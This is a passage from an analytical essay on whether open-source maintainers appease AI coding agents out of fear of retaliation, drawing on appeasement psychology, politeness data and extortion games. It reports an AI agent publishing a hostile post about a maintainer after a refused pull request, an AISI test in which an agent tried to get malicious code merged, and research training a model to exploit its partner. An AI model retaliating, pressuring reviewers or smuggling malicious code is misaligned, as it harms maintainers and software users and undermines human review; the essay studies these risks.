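The first step is plausible anyway, because an assistant can't sell a ticket it can't reach. The other two are predictions about memory and training that the index doesn't test. Ginzburg sees no judgement or intent in the process, which makes it closer to losing a customer by closing early than to retaliation. He wants businesses to publish clear rules they can enforce, rather than let every agent in.

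The argument also applies less well to open-source projects, because a shop loses money when agents stop visiting, while a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports might be glad if agents stopped coming.

### Does the fear match the record?

People who fear retaliation for an ordinary refusal overestimate how likely it is. The known cases since February 2026 are one serious public attack and one failed complaint, while maintainers reject thousands of AI-made contributions. Even if ten times as many attacks went unnoticed, a q of one in 20 would be far too high, and one in 500 is probably too high as well.

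The record is better evidence about some kinds of retaliation than others. An attack meant to shame someone needs readers, so people tend to find out about it. They may not learn of a private threat, especially if the person threatened gives in and has good reason to keep quiet.

Caution can still be reasonable. A reviewer can't infer much from an average q about the particular agent they are dealing with, whose instructions and model are usually hidden. The average could also rise quickly as agents become more capable and more numerous. L also varies a great deal between people. A maintainer with a stalker or a precarious job has more to lose from a hostile post than Shambaugh did, and can sensibly take precautions against an unlikely attack, just as people insure their homes against fire.

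But uncertainty about an agent is also a reason to be careful about approving its work. The agent in AISI's test was trying to get malicious code accepted, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who had given in to avoid trouble would have let the code through. It is therefore safer to take precautions that don't change the decision, such as asking a colleague to post the refusal.

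## Deferring, flattering, over-explaining and keeping quiet

A reviewer who fears an agent may defer to it, flatter it, over-explain a refusal or keep quiet. Psychologists have studied all of these behaviours between people, usually in offices and laboratories. Their research explains what prompts each one and how the other party benefits, but it can't show how often people behave this way towards AI agents. Figures on how polite people are to chatbots don't measure this either, though they seem to come closest.

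### Giving way

*Appeasement in human emotion, social practice, and personality* (Keltner, Young and Buswell, 1997) describes human appeasement as a sequence that begins when a person expects aggression. The person behaves in a submissive, inhibited way, which changes how the other party sees them and helps the two make peace. Embarrassment and shame placate someone the person has already offended, while modesty and shyness make a conflict less likely to begin.

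Much appeasement between people is physical, such as a blush or a lowered gaze. An agent on GitHub receives only text, so a maintainer has to appease it in words. Suppose a maintainer closes an agent's pull request and the agent replies that it will write about how the project treats contributors. The maintainer answers that they may have been hasty and that the agent probably knows this part of the code better, then reopens the request. Another maintainer might begin their first refusal with "I'm no expert on this, but", hoping to prevent a complaint.

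The agent in this example gets its code reconsidered after the maintainer had already judged it unsuitable, but what the maintainer gains is less clear. Acting submissively works on people because it changes how they feel about the person doing it, and an apology may have no such effect on software that is following its operator's instructions.

Keltner and colleagues also discuss legal and negotiation practices that stop people from appeasing one another, with both good and bad effects on their relations. A written contribution policy might likewise keep a maintainer from appeasing an agent. A maintainer who closes a pull request by citing a rule has less reason to apologise than one who makes a personal judgement, though the matplotlib agent treated a policy decision as a personal one.

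### Flattery

Edward Jones argued in his 1964 book *Ingratiation* that people make themselves agreeable in order to influence someone, usually someone more powerful. They may praise that person, agree with their opinions or do them favours. The recipient enjoys the praise and tends to believe it is sincere. Onlookers are more suspicious, particularly when they can see how much the flatterer depends on the other person.

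Flattery is appeasement when the flatterer just wants to be left alone. Most flatterers want something more, such as a raise or a good grade, but a maintainer who fears an agent would flatter it to protect themselves. They might call the agent's speed measurements impressive without checking them, or agree that the project's AI policy is unfair even though they voted for it.

Insincere praise stays in the public thread, where an agent can use it later. The matplotlib agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions for material for its attack, and an insincere compliment would have given it something better to quote. An agent could also cite the praise when it appeals to another maintainer or submits the same code elsewhere, and the new reviewer would have no way of knowing it was insincere.

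### Softening bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when nobody has threatened them. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, after "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes their 1970 experiment, in which participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for either very good or very bad news, depending on the version of the experiment, and then Lester walked in.

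In an experiment by Rosen and Tesser, participants had either good or bad news for a man. Nine immediately gave him the full message when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. Those with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was, and they took longer to say anything. The experiment was designed so that participants had no obvious reward or punishment to expect from telling him. A maintainer may therefore put off or soften a refusal without being afraid of the agent.

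Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give someone their test results. According to The Decision Lab, participants who believed the test-taker could see them were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who believed they were out of sight delivered both equally quickly. This suggests that people hesitate partly to look caring.

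In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) found more evidence of real concern for the other person. Students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's score on an exam that would decide whether the friend graduated on time, and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no detectable difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of upsetting the friend was by far the best predictor of reluctance. Fear of being blamed had a small effect, and fear of being thought insensitive did not clearly increase reluctance.

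Dibble's result probably understates how much people protect themselves when they deal with strangers, because a close friend who has failed an exam is unlikely to blame the person who tells them, and the students only had to imagine the conversation.

Concern for the recipient should matter less when the recipient is software, unless the reviewer thinks the agent has feelings. Reviewers could still want to look caring, because other people can see them in a public GitHub thread, just as the test-taker could see the participant in one version of Bond and Anderson's experiment. A maintainer may be writing for the human contributors who will read the thread later.

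None of these experiments measured over-explaining directly. The closest finding comes from Fiona Lee's research on how people in organisations pass on bad news. The Decision Lab reports that Lee found people often deliver the news but try to soften it, such as by being especially friendly. Over-explaining a refusal looks like a written version of this, though a long explanation can also just be thorough.

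Over-explaining a refusal spares the recipient an unpleasant moment, but the recipient may miss the point, which can prolong the dispute the writer hoped to avoid. A maintainer who means "no" might write that a change is interesting but perhaps not right for this release, and then add five reasons. A human newcomer would probably take the hint, but an agent instructed to keep going could return for the next release with an answer to each reason, and the maintainer would have to refuse it again.

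### Keeping quiet

Silence at work is common even among people with secure professional jobs. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and advertising, recruited through part-time MBA classes. All but six could recall an occasion when something important troubled them and they felt they couldn't bring it up. Only around half were usually at ease about voicing concerns. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5% mentioned.

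Milliken and colleagues report that employees' most common reason for keeping quiet was fear that others would see them in a bad light and that this would damage relationships they valued. An agent that publishes a post calling a maintainer a bigoted gatekeeper threatens much the same harm, except that the audience is strangers and future employers instead of coworkers.

Suppose a maintainer notices that one account has sent the same suspicious change to six projects, including their own. They close their copy without comment, but don't report the account or warn the other five projects. The operator gains time, and five other reviewers have to discover the problem for themselves. This silence may do more damage than flattery, and it is harder to detect because, unlike a compliment, a missing report leaves no record.

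But people also keep quiet when they think speaking up would achieve nothing. In NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan report a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless contributed to silence. A maintainer who has seen banned accounts return under new names might skip the report for this reason alone.

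Unclear duties make the problem worse. According to The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility and found that people distorted what they told their supervisors more when their own roles were ambiguous. In a volunteer project, it may be nobody's job to report an agent's account. The lack of a report wouldn't show whether the maintainer was afraid, felt powerless or assumed somebody else would deal with it.

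### Freelancers who try to pacify an algorithm

Workers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr provide some of the best evidence of people appeasing software. Algorithms help govern these platforms, but workers can't see how the algorithms make decisions, and the rules change quickly. *Pacifying the Algorithm* (Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, 2020) analysed 12,294 comments from an online community of digital freelancers to examine how they tried to comply with rules they could only guess at.

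The freelancers undervalued their work, avoided drawing attention, limited their contact with clients and restrained their emotions. Bucher and colleagues call these habits "anticipatory compliance practices", because workers adopted them in advance to make sure they could stay on the platform. A freelancer might charge less than a job is worth so that the client has no reason to leave a bad rating.

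These habits resemble behaviour that psychologists have described between people. Undervaluing one's work is a kind of modesty, and staying under the radar is close to silence. Workers can adopt these habits without thinking that the algorithm has feelings or can take offence, simply because it can hurt them and they don't know what would make it do so. A maintainer who faces an unknown agent is in a similar position. They can't see its instructions and may avoid anything that could conceivably provoke it.

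Precautions of this kind are also hard to unlearn. If a freelancer avoids a certain phrase and nothing bad happens, they can't tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed. *Pacifying the Algorithm* concludes that workers help create the algorithm's power by complying in advance, and that complying adds to their work. Maintainers could give agents power in the same way. If enough of them softened their refusals after reading about the matplotlib dispute, agents that had never threatened anyone would get gentler treatment.

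The evidence is limited even for freelancers, because the comments came from people who chose to post in an online community and may have been more worried about the algorithm than people who didn't post. The comments are also workers' own accounts of how they responded to penalties they believed in, so they don't show how common each habit is or whether the penalties were real.

The comparison with AI agents is weaker still, because a platform has much more power over a freelancer than an agent normally has over a maintainer. A platform can cut off a freelancer's income, whereas a maintainer usually needs nothing from the agent. In a 2021 study of freelancers facing an opaque rating system, Hatim Rahman found that some experimented to see what affected their scores while others restricted their activity, depending on how successful they were, how much they relied on the work and whether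 they had suffered setbacks. By analogy, a maintainer who has already been the target of a hostile post may be more cautious than a colleague who has only read about it.

### How many people are polite to AI out of fear?

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, which the publisher Future ran in December 2024. Among participants who use AI, 12% said they were polite to it because they feared the consequences of a robot uprising. TechRadar, which Future owns, incorrectly reported the figure as 12% of respondents.

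About half of the participants used AI. Among American users, 67% said they were polite to it, and 18% of those gave an uprising as their reason, which is 12% of all American AI users. The British figures are almost the same. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* made a different mistake and reported the 12% as a share of *polite* users.

| Share citing a robot uprising as their reason for politeness | United States | United Kingdom |
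| --- | --- | --- |
| Of polite AI users | 18% | 17% |
| Of all AI users | 12% | 12% |
| Of everyone surveyed | 6% | 5% |

The finding therefore comes from roughly 60 people. The other polite users all said they were polite because it was nice or the right thing to do. Since the two reasons add up to 100%, participants probably had to choose between them. Someone who said "please" to get better answers, or who had never thought about it, would have had no suitable option.

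Politeness looks very different in records of real conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (November 2026) covers 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. Of these, 81.5% were blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite and 0.9% rude. Only 0.4%, or about 1,000 conversations, were deferential, meaning that the user apologised or hedged so heavily that they put themselves below the AI, as in "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly...".

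The users also showed little sign of deferring to the AI's judgement. They reworked its output far more often than they used it unchanged. About half of the conversations had some misunderstanding or difficulty, and in 78.7% of those the user tried to fix it. When the AI refused a request, some users pressured it to comply with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority.

A model assigned all of these labels. To check its accuracy, the researchers compared its answers with their own on only ten conversations for each kind of label, taken from a separate public collection. At first, its answers matched theirs 56% of the time. They then rewrote its instructions until its answers matched on all ten, which doesn't show how accurate it would be on new conversations. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the labels would have to be very inaccurate for the true figure to be a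 majority rather than 6%.

### Why the survey and the logs disagree

Only 6% of conversations were polite or deferential. If two-thirds of users were polite in every conversation, and everyone used AI equally often, the share would have been about two-thirds. Much of the gap probably comes from people overstating how polite they are.

Memory may contribute too. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites research by Lazebnik and colleagues showing that people become less polite over the course of an interaction with AI, and that this happens faster than it does between people. A user who starts with "please" and then sends ten bare commands may honestly remember being polite, while a model that classifies the whole conversation could reasonably label it blunt.

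The survey counted each person once, but in the logs, someone who starts 30 conversations a day can appear far more often than someone who starts one a month. If heavy users are brisker, the logs will make the typical user seem blunter than they are. The survey also included smart speakers, and people may speak to a device in the kitchen differently from how they type at work.

Habits may also have changed between the survey and the logs. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) examined 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with a greeting, a thank-you or another marker of politeness fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. The decline could reflect different people joining ChatGPT rather than individuals becoming ruder. Even the 2023 figure is far below what people told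 Future, so a change in habits can explain only a small part of the gap.

### Neither figure measures fear of an agent

Šekrst and Karlić suggest that the politeness that remained in 2025 comes from a stable minority acting out of "futuristic caution", a light-hearted term for staying on good terms with future machines. The similarity between their 10.9% and the survey's 12% isn't evidence for this, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of people. Their data also don't show why people were polite, and habit explains a leftover "please" just as well.

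The survey asked about motive, but many people would choose the robot uprising option as a joke. Those who meant it were worried about machines in general, not a particular agent. A person could sincerely fear an uprising and thank an agent for its work, but still close every bad pull request it opens.

The logs have the opposite problem, because they show how people wrote but not why. They also exclude Claude's agentic products and come from private chats in which users ask for help, where a chatbot can't normally publish an attack on the user. The low rate of deference therefore shows that people don't usually grovel to AI when they have little to fear from it, but not how they would treat an agent that had just threatened to write about them.

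Ordinary chatbot use doesn't provide a baseline for maintainers either. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite other research in which people softened their language for human partners but were more direct with AI. But maintainers who can't tell which they are writing to may be polite in case it is a person.

### Being kind to get better work

Some people recommend being kind to agents because, in IBTimes UK's summary of the idea, politeness could help agents deliver better results. The *New York Times* reporter Erin Griffith discussed the idea on the podcast *Hard Fork*. Being kind for this reason isn't appeasement, because it involves no fear of the agent.

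Yin and colleagues (2024), as quoted by Šekrst and Karlić, found that impolite prompts could lead to more bias, more wrong answers and more refusals. Very respectful prompts didn't reliably do better than moderately polite ones, and the best level of politeness varied by language and model. Models probably respond this way because they reproduce patterns in their training text, as Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest, so the effect needn't involve anything like hurt feelings.

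Stronger claims have less evidence behind them. An executive at the marketing company Botify told TechRadar that polite prompts can improve performance by "up to 30%", but the article doesn't identify the studies. Yin and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and their results concern the quality of answers, so the results can't show that a polite refusal makes an agent less likely to retaliate.

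The advice is most useful to an operator who is correcting their own agent and wants a better next attempt, and less useful to a maintainer who is closing a pull request and doesn't want another. Even for the operator, the evidence supports only ordinary civility. A maintainer who writes "No, thank you, this task is for human contributors" is being civil enough.

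## Whether giving way pays: games against a computer that extorts

A maintainer who approves a bad pull request to avoid an attack may be left alone, or may face the same demand again. Game theorists have worked out when such concessions benefit the person making them, and two experiments have tested how people respond to a computer that takes an unfair share of a joint gain. The players had only small sums at stake and the computer made no threats, so the results are about self-interest and fairness, and apply to a frightened maintainer only by analogy.

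### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs researchers use most often, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

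When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. A player using tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each gets 3 points in every round.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple rule of play can force the other player to accept an unfair share, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. Such a rule, called an extortion strategy, makes cooperation the other player's best reply while its user takes most of the gain. It depends only on what happened in the previous round.

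Both experiments used a computer program that plays one of these strategies. It defects in the first round, and each later move depends on the previous round. If both players cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.692. If the human cooperated and the program defected, it cooperates with probability 0.538. If the human defected, it always defects.

Suppose the human cooperates in every round, and let x be the share of rounds in which the computer cooperates in the long run. The computer's next move depends only on its last one, so

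x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x)

which gives x ≈ 0.636. The human gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, or about 1.91 a round. The computer gets 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the others, or about 3.73.

If the human defects in every round instead, the computer does too, and both get 1 point a round. Compared with that, full cooperation gains the human 0.91 points a round and the computer 2.73, three times as much.

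In any long game, the computer gains three times as much as the human, however the human plays. The table shows why, using the exact probabilities of 9/13 and 7/13. Its last column is the computer's chance of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in this round.

| Outcome of a round | Computer's gain above 1 | Human's gain above 1 | Computer's gain minus three times the human's | Change in the computer's chance of cooperating |
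| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/13 |
| Only the computer cooperates | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1 |
| Only the human cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last number is one-thirteenth of the number before it. Over a long game, the last column must average zero, because the computer can't keep becoming more cooperative, or less, forever. The column before it must then average zero too, so the computer's average gain is three times the human's.

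The factor can be set to values other than three. With a factor of five, the best scores are 3.94 for the computer and 1.59 for the human. As the factor grows, the human's best score falls towards 1, which they could get by defecting every time, so an extortioner has to leave the other player something above that.

### Sixty students against extortionate and generous programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people would accept this kind of bargain. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program, which was extortionate for half the students and generous for the other half. Each kind of program had a strong and a mild version, and the strong extortioner was the program described above.

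The generous programs always cooperated after the student cooperated and sometimes cooperated after the student defected. They could not end up ahead of the student in the long run. Against every program, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round.

The students sat in groups of six behind partitions, and their instructions mentioned neither a computer nor a human opponent, so many of them probably assumed they were playing one of the other five.

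The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate ones rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. By the end, a third of the students facing extortionate programs were refusing to cooperate at all, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

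The extortionate programs still earned more than their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students who cooperated 10% less often with the strong extortioner cost the program about 2.9 cents and themselves about 1.1 cents per round.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as punishment for unfairness. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The students might also have had too little time to learn which choices earned the most, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered a similar reward for cooperating.

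McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* and also favour fairness as the explanation. They simulated one learner that tried only to raise its own payoff and another that tried to keep the two players' payoffs equal and their total high. The second learner, like the students, did not cooperate fully with the extortioner, but the first did.

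But students who just copied the other player's last move would have produced about the same pattern. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time when the program had just cooperated and 22.0% when it had not. The extortioner opens with a defection and never cooperates after both players have defected, so a student who copies it soon gets stuck in mutual defection, even with no wish to punish it. The generous programs sometimes cooperate after mutual defection, and a student who copies that move starts cooperating again.

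### A longer game against a known machine

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that 60 rounds were too few and that people would play differently if they knew their opponent was a computer. They tested the strong extortioner and the strong generous program against 256 students in eight groups of 32. The groups played either 60 or 500 rounds, and half the groups knew they were playing a computer.

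| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students not told | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| Students told | No detectable difference | Extortion earned more |

In the 500-round games with disclosure, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous one 2.263. The students cooperated about equally with both, in 68.4% of rounds against the extortionate program and 64.5% against the generous one. Against the extortionate program, their cooperation rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. By the three-to-one rule, these students earned about 1.65 points a round, more than the 1 they would have got by always defecting but less than the 1.91 for always cooperating.

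The result is also partly due to the generous program's poor performance. Students who knew it was a machine defected against it in more than a third of rounds, although cooperating would have earned them more. Other research suggests that people have fewer scruples with machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites work by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

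Telling people that they faced a computer was not enough to make extortion earn more. McAvoy and colleagues write that people who know this cooperate equally with the extortionate and generous programs, but Wang and colleagues found equal cooperation only over 500 rounds. In the 60-round groups, students who knew still cooperated significantly more with the generous program.

In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, introduced as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. The same language model played all three, but the label affected most measures of cooperation.

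### Is this giving in?

The two experiments suggest that people will give up money to punish unfairness from an opponent who seems human, and that they do so less against an opponent they know is a machine, once they have learned what earns them the most. The students who cooperated with the extortionate program, knowing it was a machine, were acting in their own interest. Neither experiment measured fear, and the program could do nothing worse than defect. It couldn't threaten anyone or show anger, which can also win concessions in bargaining.

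The students' situation also differed from a maintainer's in two ways. A student who cooperated fully with the extortioner got 1.91 points instead of 1, so both sides gained, though unequally. A maintainer who approves bad code to avoid an attack gains nothing and, at best, loses less. And the students had to keep playing, while a maintainer can close a pull request and stop replying.

Still, if people punish machines less than they punish other people, an agent that pushes for more than it should get may meet less resistance than a person would, even from reviewers who aren't afraid of it.

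Anwar and Georgalos found more recent signs of this with a language model. In their experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with slightly different payoffs, against either GPT-5.2 or another person. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, used by 40% of players. Against the AI, tit-for-tat disappeared, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally, which an estimated 40% did, compared with 15% against a person. Players also carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

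The AI rarely defected first, so people had little to punish. Anwar and Georgalos warn that such peaceful play makes it hard to distinguish people who would always cooperate from those who would stop after a betrayal. Someone used to a well-behaved AI might be slow to react if it began to extort, but this experiment couldn't show that.

### Will a refusal change the other side's behaviour?

Cooperating fully is the best reply to an extortionate program only if the program's rule is fixed. Press and Dyson describe an extortioner who has set a strategy and "gone to lunch", so resisting lowers the player's score without changing the strategy. If the extortioner can adjust, the game becomes more like an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing then lowers the player's score now but may bring a better offer later.

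A person can also be the one who follows a fixed rule. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, studied "unbending" strategies, which make fairness the extortioner's best choice. These include the generous kind that Hilbe and colleagues gave their programs.

Suppose a person always follows the strong generous program's rule. An extortioner that demands three times the person's gain will then average 2.5 points a round, and the person 1.5. If the extortioner demanded only an equal share, both would average 3. An extortioner that adjusts its play to raise its own score should therefore become fair. Until it does, the person gets 1.5 points a round instead of the 1.91 they would get by yielding.

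That wait may never end if the other side wants something besides points. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired people for 49 rounds and, in some pairs, offered a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead. Some players extorted their partners to win it. The partners often defected in response, but the extortioners didn't soften, and where only one player could win the bonus, most extortioners became less cooperative towards the end. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in pairs with no bonus, and extortion was worthwhile only because of the €10.

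An agent's operator may have an outside motive of this kind, such as wanting attention. An instruction like "Don't stand down", which the matplotlib agent had, could make an agent just as stubborn without any motive. Refusing such an agent may not make it behave better, though a maintainer may still have good reason to refuse.

Language models don't seem to extort by default. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered them in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. They showed the traits of good cooperators, including not defecting first and responding when provoked. They also adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. A firm refusal might therefore influence an agent during a single exchange, but the effect may not last if the agent starts each session fresh.

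Training can produce a more exploitative player. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to influence how another model learned. When two copies learned independently, both ended up defecting and got 1 point a round. The specially trained model instead steered its partner into play that it could exploit. No people took part, and the partner was updated after every 20 rounds, so this doesn't show that a model could steer a human reviewer this way.

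### One demand or many

If an agent makes only one demand, will never come back, and nobody else will find out, a maintainer can compare the harm of giving way with the expected harm of refusing. Giving way is sometimes the better choice. For example, a maintainer who could avoid a serious attack by renaming a variable should probably rename it.

The calculation changes if other agents might make the same demand. In *The chain store paradox* (1978), Selten imagined a chain with a store in each of several towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the early rivals to deter the later ones.

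The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* shows why this is hard to justify, using a chain with 20 markets. When the last rival opens, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it will share the market. The 19th rival knows this. A price war against it wouldn't frighten the 20th, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so the chain never fights.

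Two pairs of economists, Kreps and Wilson and Milgrom and Roberts, proposed a solution in 1982. Rivals may suspect that the chain enjoys price wars. Even if this is unlikely, a chain that hates them can fight early so that rivals keep suspecting it. If it gave way once, the suspicion would end and all the later rivals would open shops.

For a maintainer, approving bad code under threat is like sharing the market, while refusing it and putting up with an attack is like fighting a price war. Selten's argument against fighting depends on everyone knowing which rival is the last, and a maintainer never knows which agent will be the last. The maintainer therefore has a stronger reason to build a reputation than the chain with 20 stores does, provided that agents or their operators pay attention to that reputation.

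### When fighting wears the defender down

Building a reputation for resisting uses up resources, and someone who fights every early challenge may have none left for later ones. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that this can make concessions sensible for states with several possible enemies. Treisman defines appeasement as one-sided concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict.

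This small example follows the rules of Treisman's model. A government collects a tax of 15 from each of two provinces, which decide one after the other whether to refuse. If a province refuses, the government can let it off or fight, and a fight costs each side 10. A strong government wins and collects the 15 anyway, while a weak one collects nothing. The provinces think there is a 70% chance that the government is strong.

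A weak government won't fight the second province, because there is no other province left to deter. If the second province refuses to pay, it therefore has a 70% chance of losing 25 and a 30% chance of losing nothing, an average loss of 17.5. It is better off paying the 15, unless the government has already revealed that it is weak. A weak government should therefore fight the first province, because it loses 10 by fighting but keeps the 15 from the second.

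Now suppose that fighting wears the government down, so that after one war even a strong government could collect only 7.5 from the second province. It wouldn't spend 10 to collect that, and the second province knows this, so it refuses to pay. If the government had let the first province off, a war with the second would still have been worth fighting, so the second would have paid. Letting the first province off also wouldn't make the government look weak, because a strong government would have done the same.

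| Government's total from both provinces | Fights the first province | Lets the first province off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong, fighting doesn't wear it down | 20 | 5 |
| Weak, fighting doesn't wear it down | 5 | 0 |
| Strong, fighting wears it down | 5 | 15 |
| Weak, fighting wears it down | −10 | 15 |

The top two rows assume that the second province takes a concession to the first as a sign of weakness.

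Treisman argues that selective appeasement slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the consequences. Treisman accepts that appeasement doesn't always reverse such a decline, but it often seems to work better than fighting to show resolve.

Maintainers also have limited time and patience. One who spends 40 hours answering an attack has 40 fewer hours for reviewing code, and may be too worn out to refuse the next aggressive agent. But a maintainer can refuse by closing the pull request with one sentence instead of writing a long rebuttal, which saves most of the effort and concedes nothing about the code. Treisman's government can't do this, because it has to go to war to collect a tax from a province that refuses to pay.

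The argument for appeasement also assumes that challengers dislike fighting. If a fight cost the second province nothing beyond the tax, refusing would cost it 10.5 on average, less than 15, so it would refuse whether or not the government had saved its strength. Treisman notes in a later version of the model that if a challenger's cost of fighting is too low, neither fighting nor appeasing will deter it.

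An agent comes close to this case, since it can write another angry post with almost no effort. Neither conceding to one agent nor winning a long argument with it is then likely to help a maintainer deter the next. Penalizing the operator may work better, for example by blocking an account that the operator values and can't easily replace.

The model also leaves out anyone who depends on the government's decision. When a maintainer gives way on code, the people who use the software bear some of the harm. A concession can therefore make sense for a tired maintainer and still be bad for the project.

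### When many agents can read one concession

A concession in a public GitHub thread can reach far more challengers than the second province in Treisman's model or the 20 rivals in Selten's. The thread may stay online for years, and an agent can easily search old threads.

Suppose giving way once saves a maintainer two hours on average. If 1,000 agents later read the thread, 1% of them try the same threat, and each attempt takes half an hour to deal with, those attempts take five hours in total. These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence so far that agents look for maintainers who give in easily. But in AISI's tests, agents found and used instructions that another agent had left on GitHub.

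What the readers learn from a concession depends on how it looks. In Treisman's model, a concession is a sign of weakness only if a strong defender would have refused. An approval without comment looks like any other approval, even if the maintainer was worried about an attack. But if a maintainer closes a pull request, receives a threat, and then reopens and merges the request an hour later, anyone can see that the threat worked.

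Hiding concessions would reduce the damage to the maintainer's reputation, but it would also hide them from other maintainers, who might have caught the bad code. A maintainer who feels forced to give way would do better to tell a colleague privately than to tell no one.

Public records can help an extortioner too. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a game in which players met a different partner in every round. One player in each pair did best to cooperate as long as the other cooperated more than a quarter of the time, so the second player could defect fairly often without losing the first one's cooperation.

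When the new partner could see how often the second player had cooperated in the past, 34% of second players who chose round by round and 59% of those who set a rule in advance got more than they would have from steady mutual cooperation. When the partner could see only the second player's last move, none did. The visible record showed strangers that the player cooperated often enough to be worth dealing with, but not often enough for them to expect fair treatment.

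By analogy, an agent with a long public record of useful code and occasional attacks after refusals could get more out of maintainers than a new account making the same threat. Maintainers would know the agent was often worth working with and would have reason to believe its threat.

A project can use its own record in the same way. If it has a written rule that threats never reopen a pull request, and its old threads show that maintainers follow it, an agent or operator who checks will see that a threat would gain nothing. Like Press and Dyson's player who has gone to lunch, no individual maintainer can be talked out of the rule. The rule won't deter an agent that doesn't read old threads, but the maintainer can point to it when refusing.

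## Experiments with angry, pleading and punishing machines

The computer in the extortion games showed no feelings and made no threats. Other researchers have given machines angry faces, had robots give orders and punishments, and written chatbot messages that plead with users not to leave. People sometimes gave way to these machines and sometimes laughed at them. None of the experiments measured fear of retaliation, so they apply to a frightened reviewer only by analogy. Some still help explain why people give way.

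### Anger in a negotiation

Showing anger in a negotiation often wins concessions from other people. Van Kleef and colleagues suggested in 2004 that this happens because people take an opponent's anger as a sign of high demands, so they lower their own to avoid ending up with no deal.

In 2011, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested whether anger also helps a computer negotiate (*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*). They told 150 students that they would negotiate with computer agents over the sale of mobile phones. Each student played the seller and bargained over price, warranty and service contract for up to six rounds. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, and failing to agree was worth nothing. More points gave a student a better chance of winning $100.

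The computer made the same sequence of offers to everyone. After the student's first, third and fifth offers, it displayed anger, happiness or no emotion, either on an animated face or in text such as "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off".

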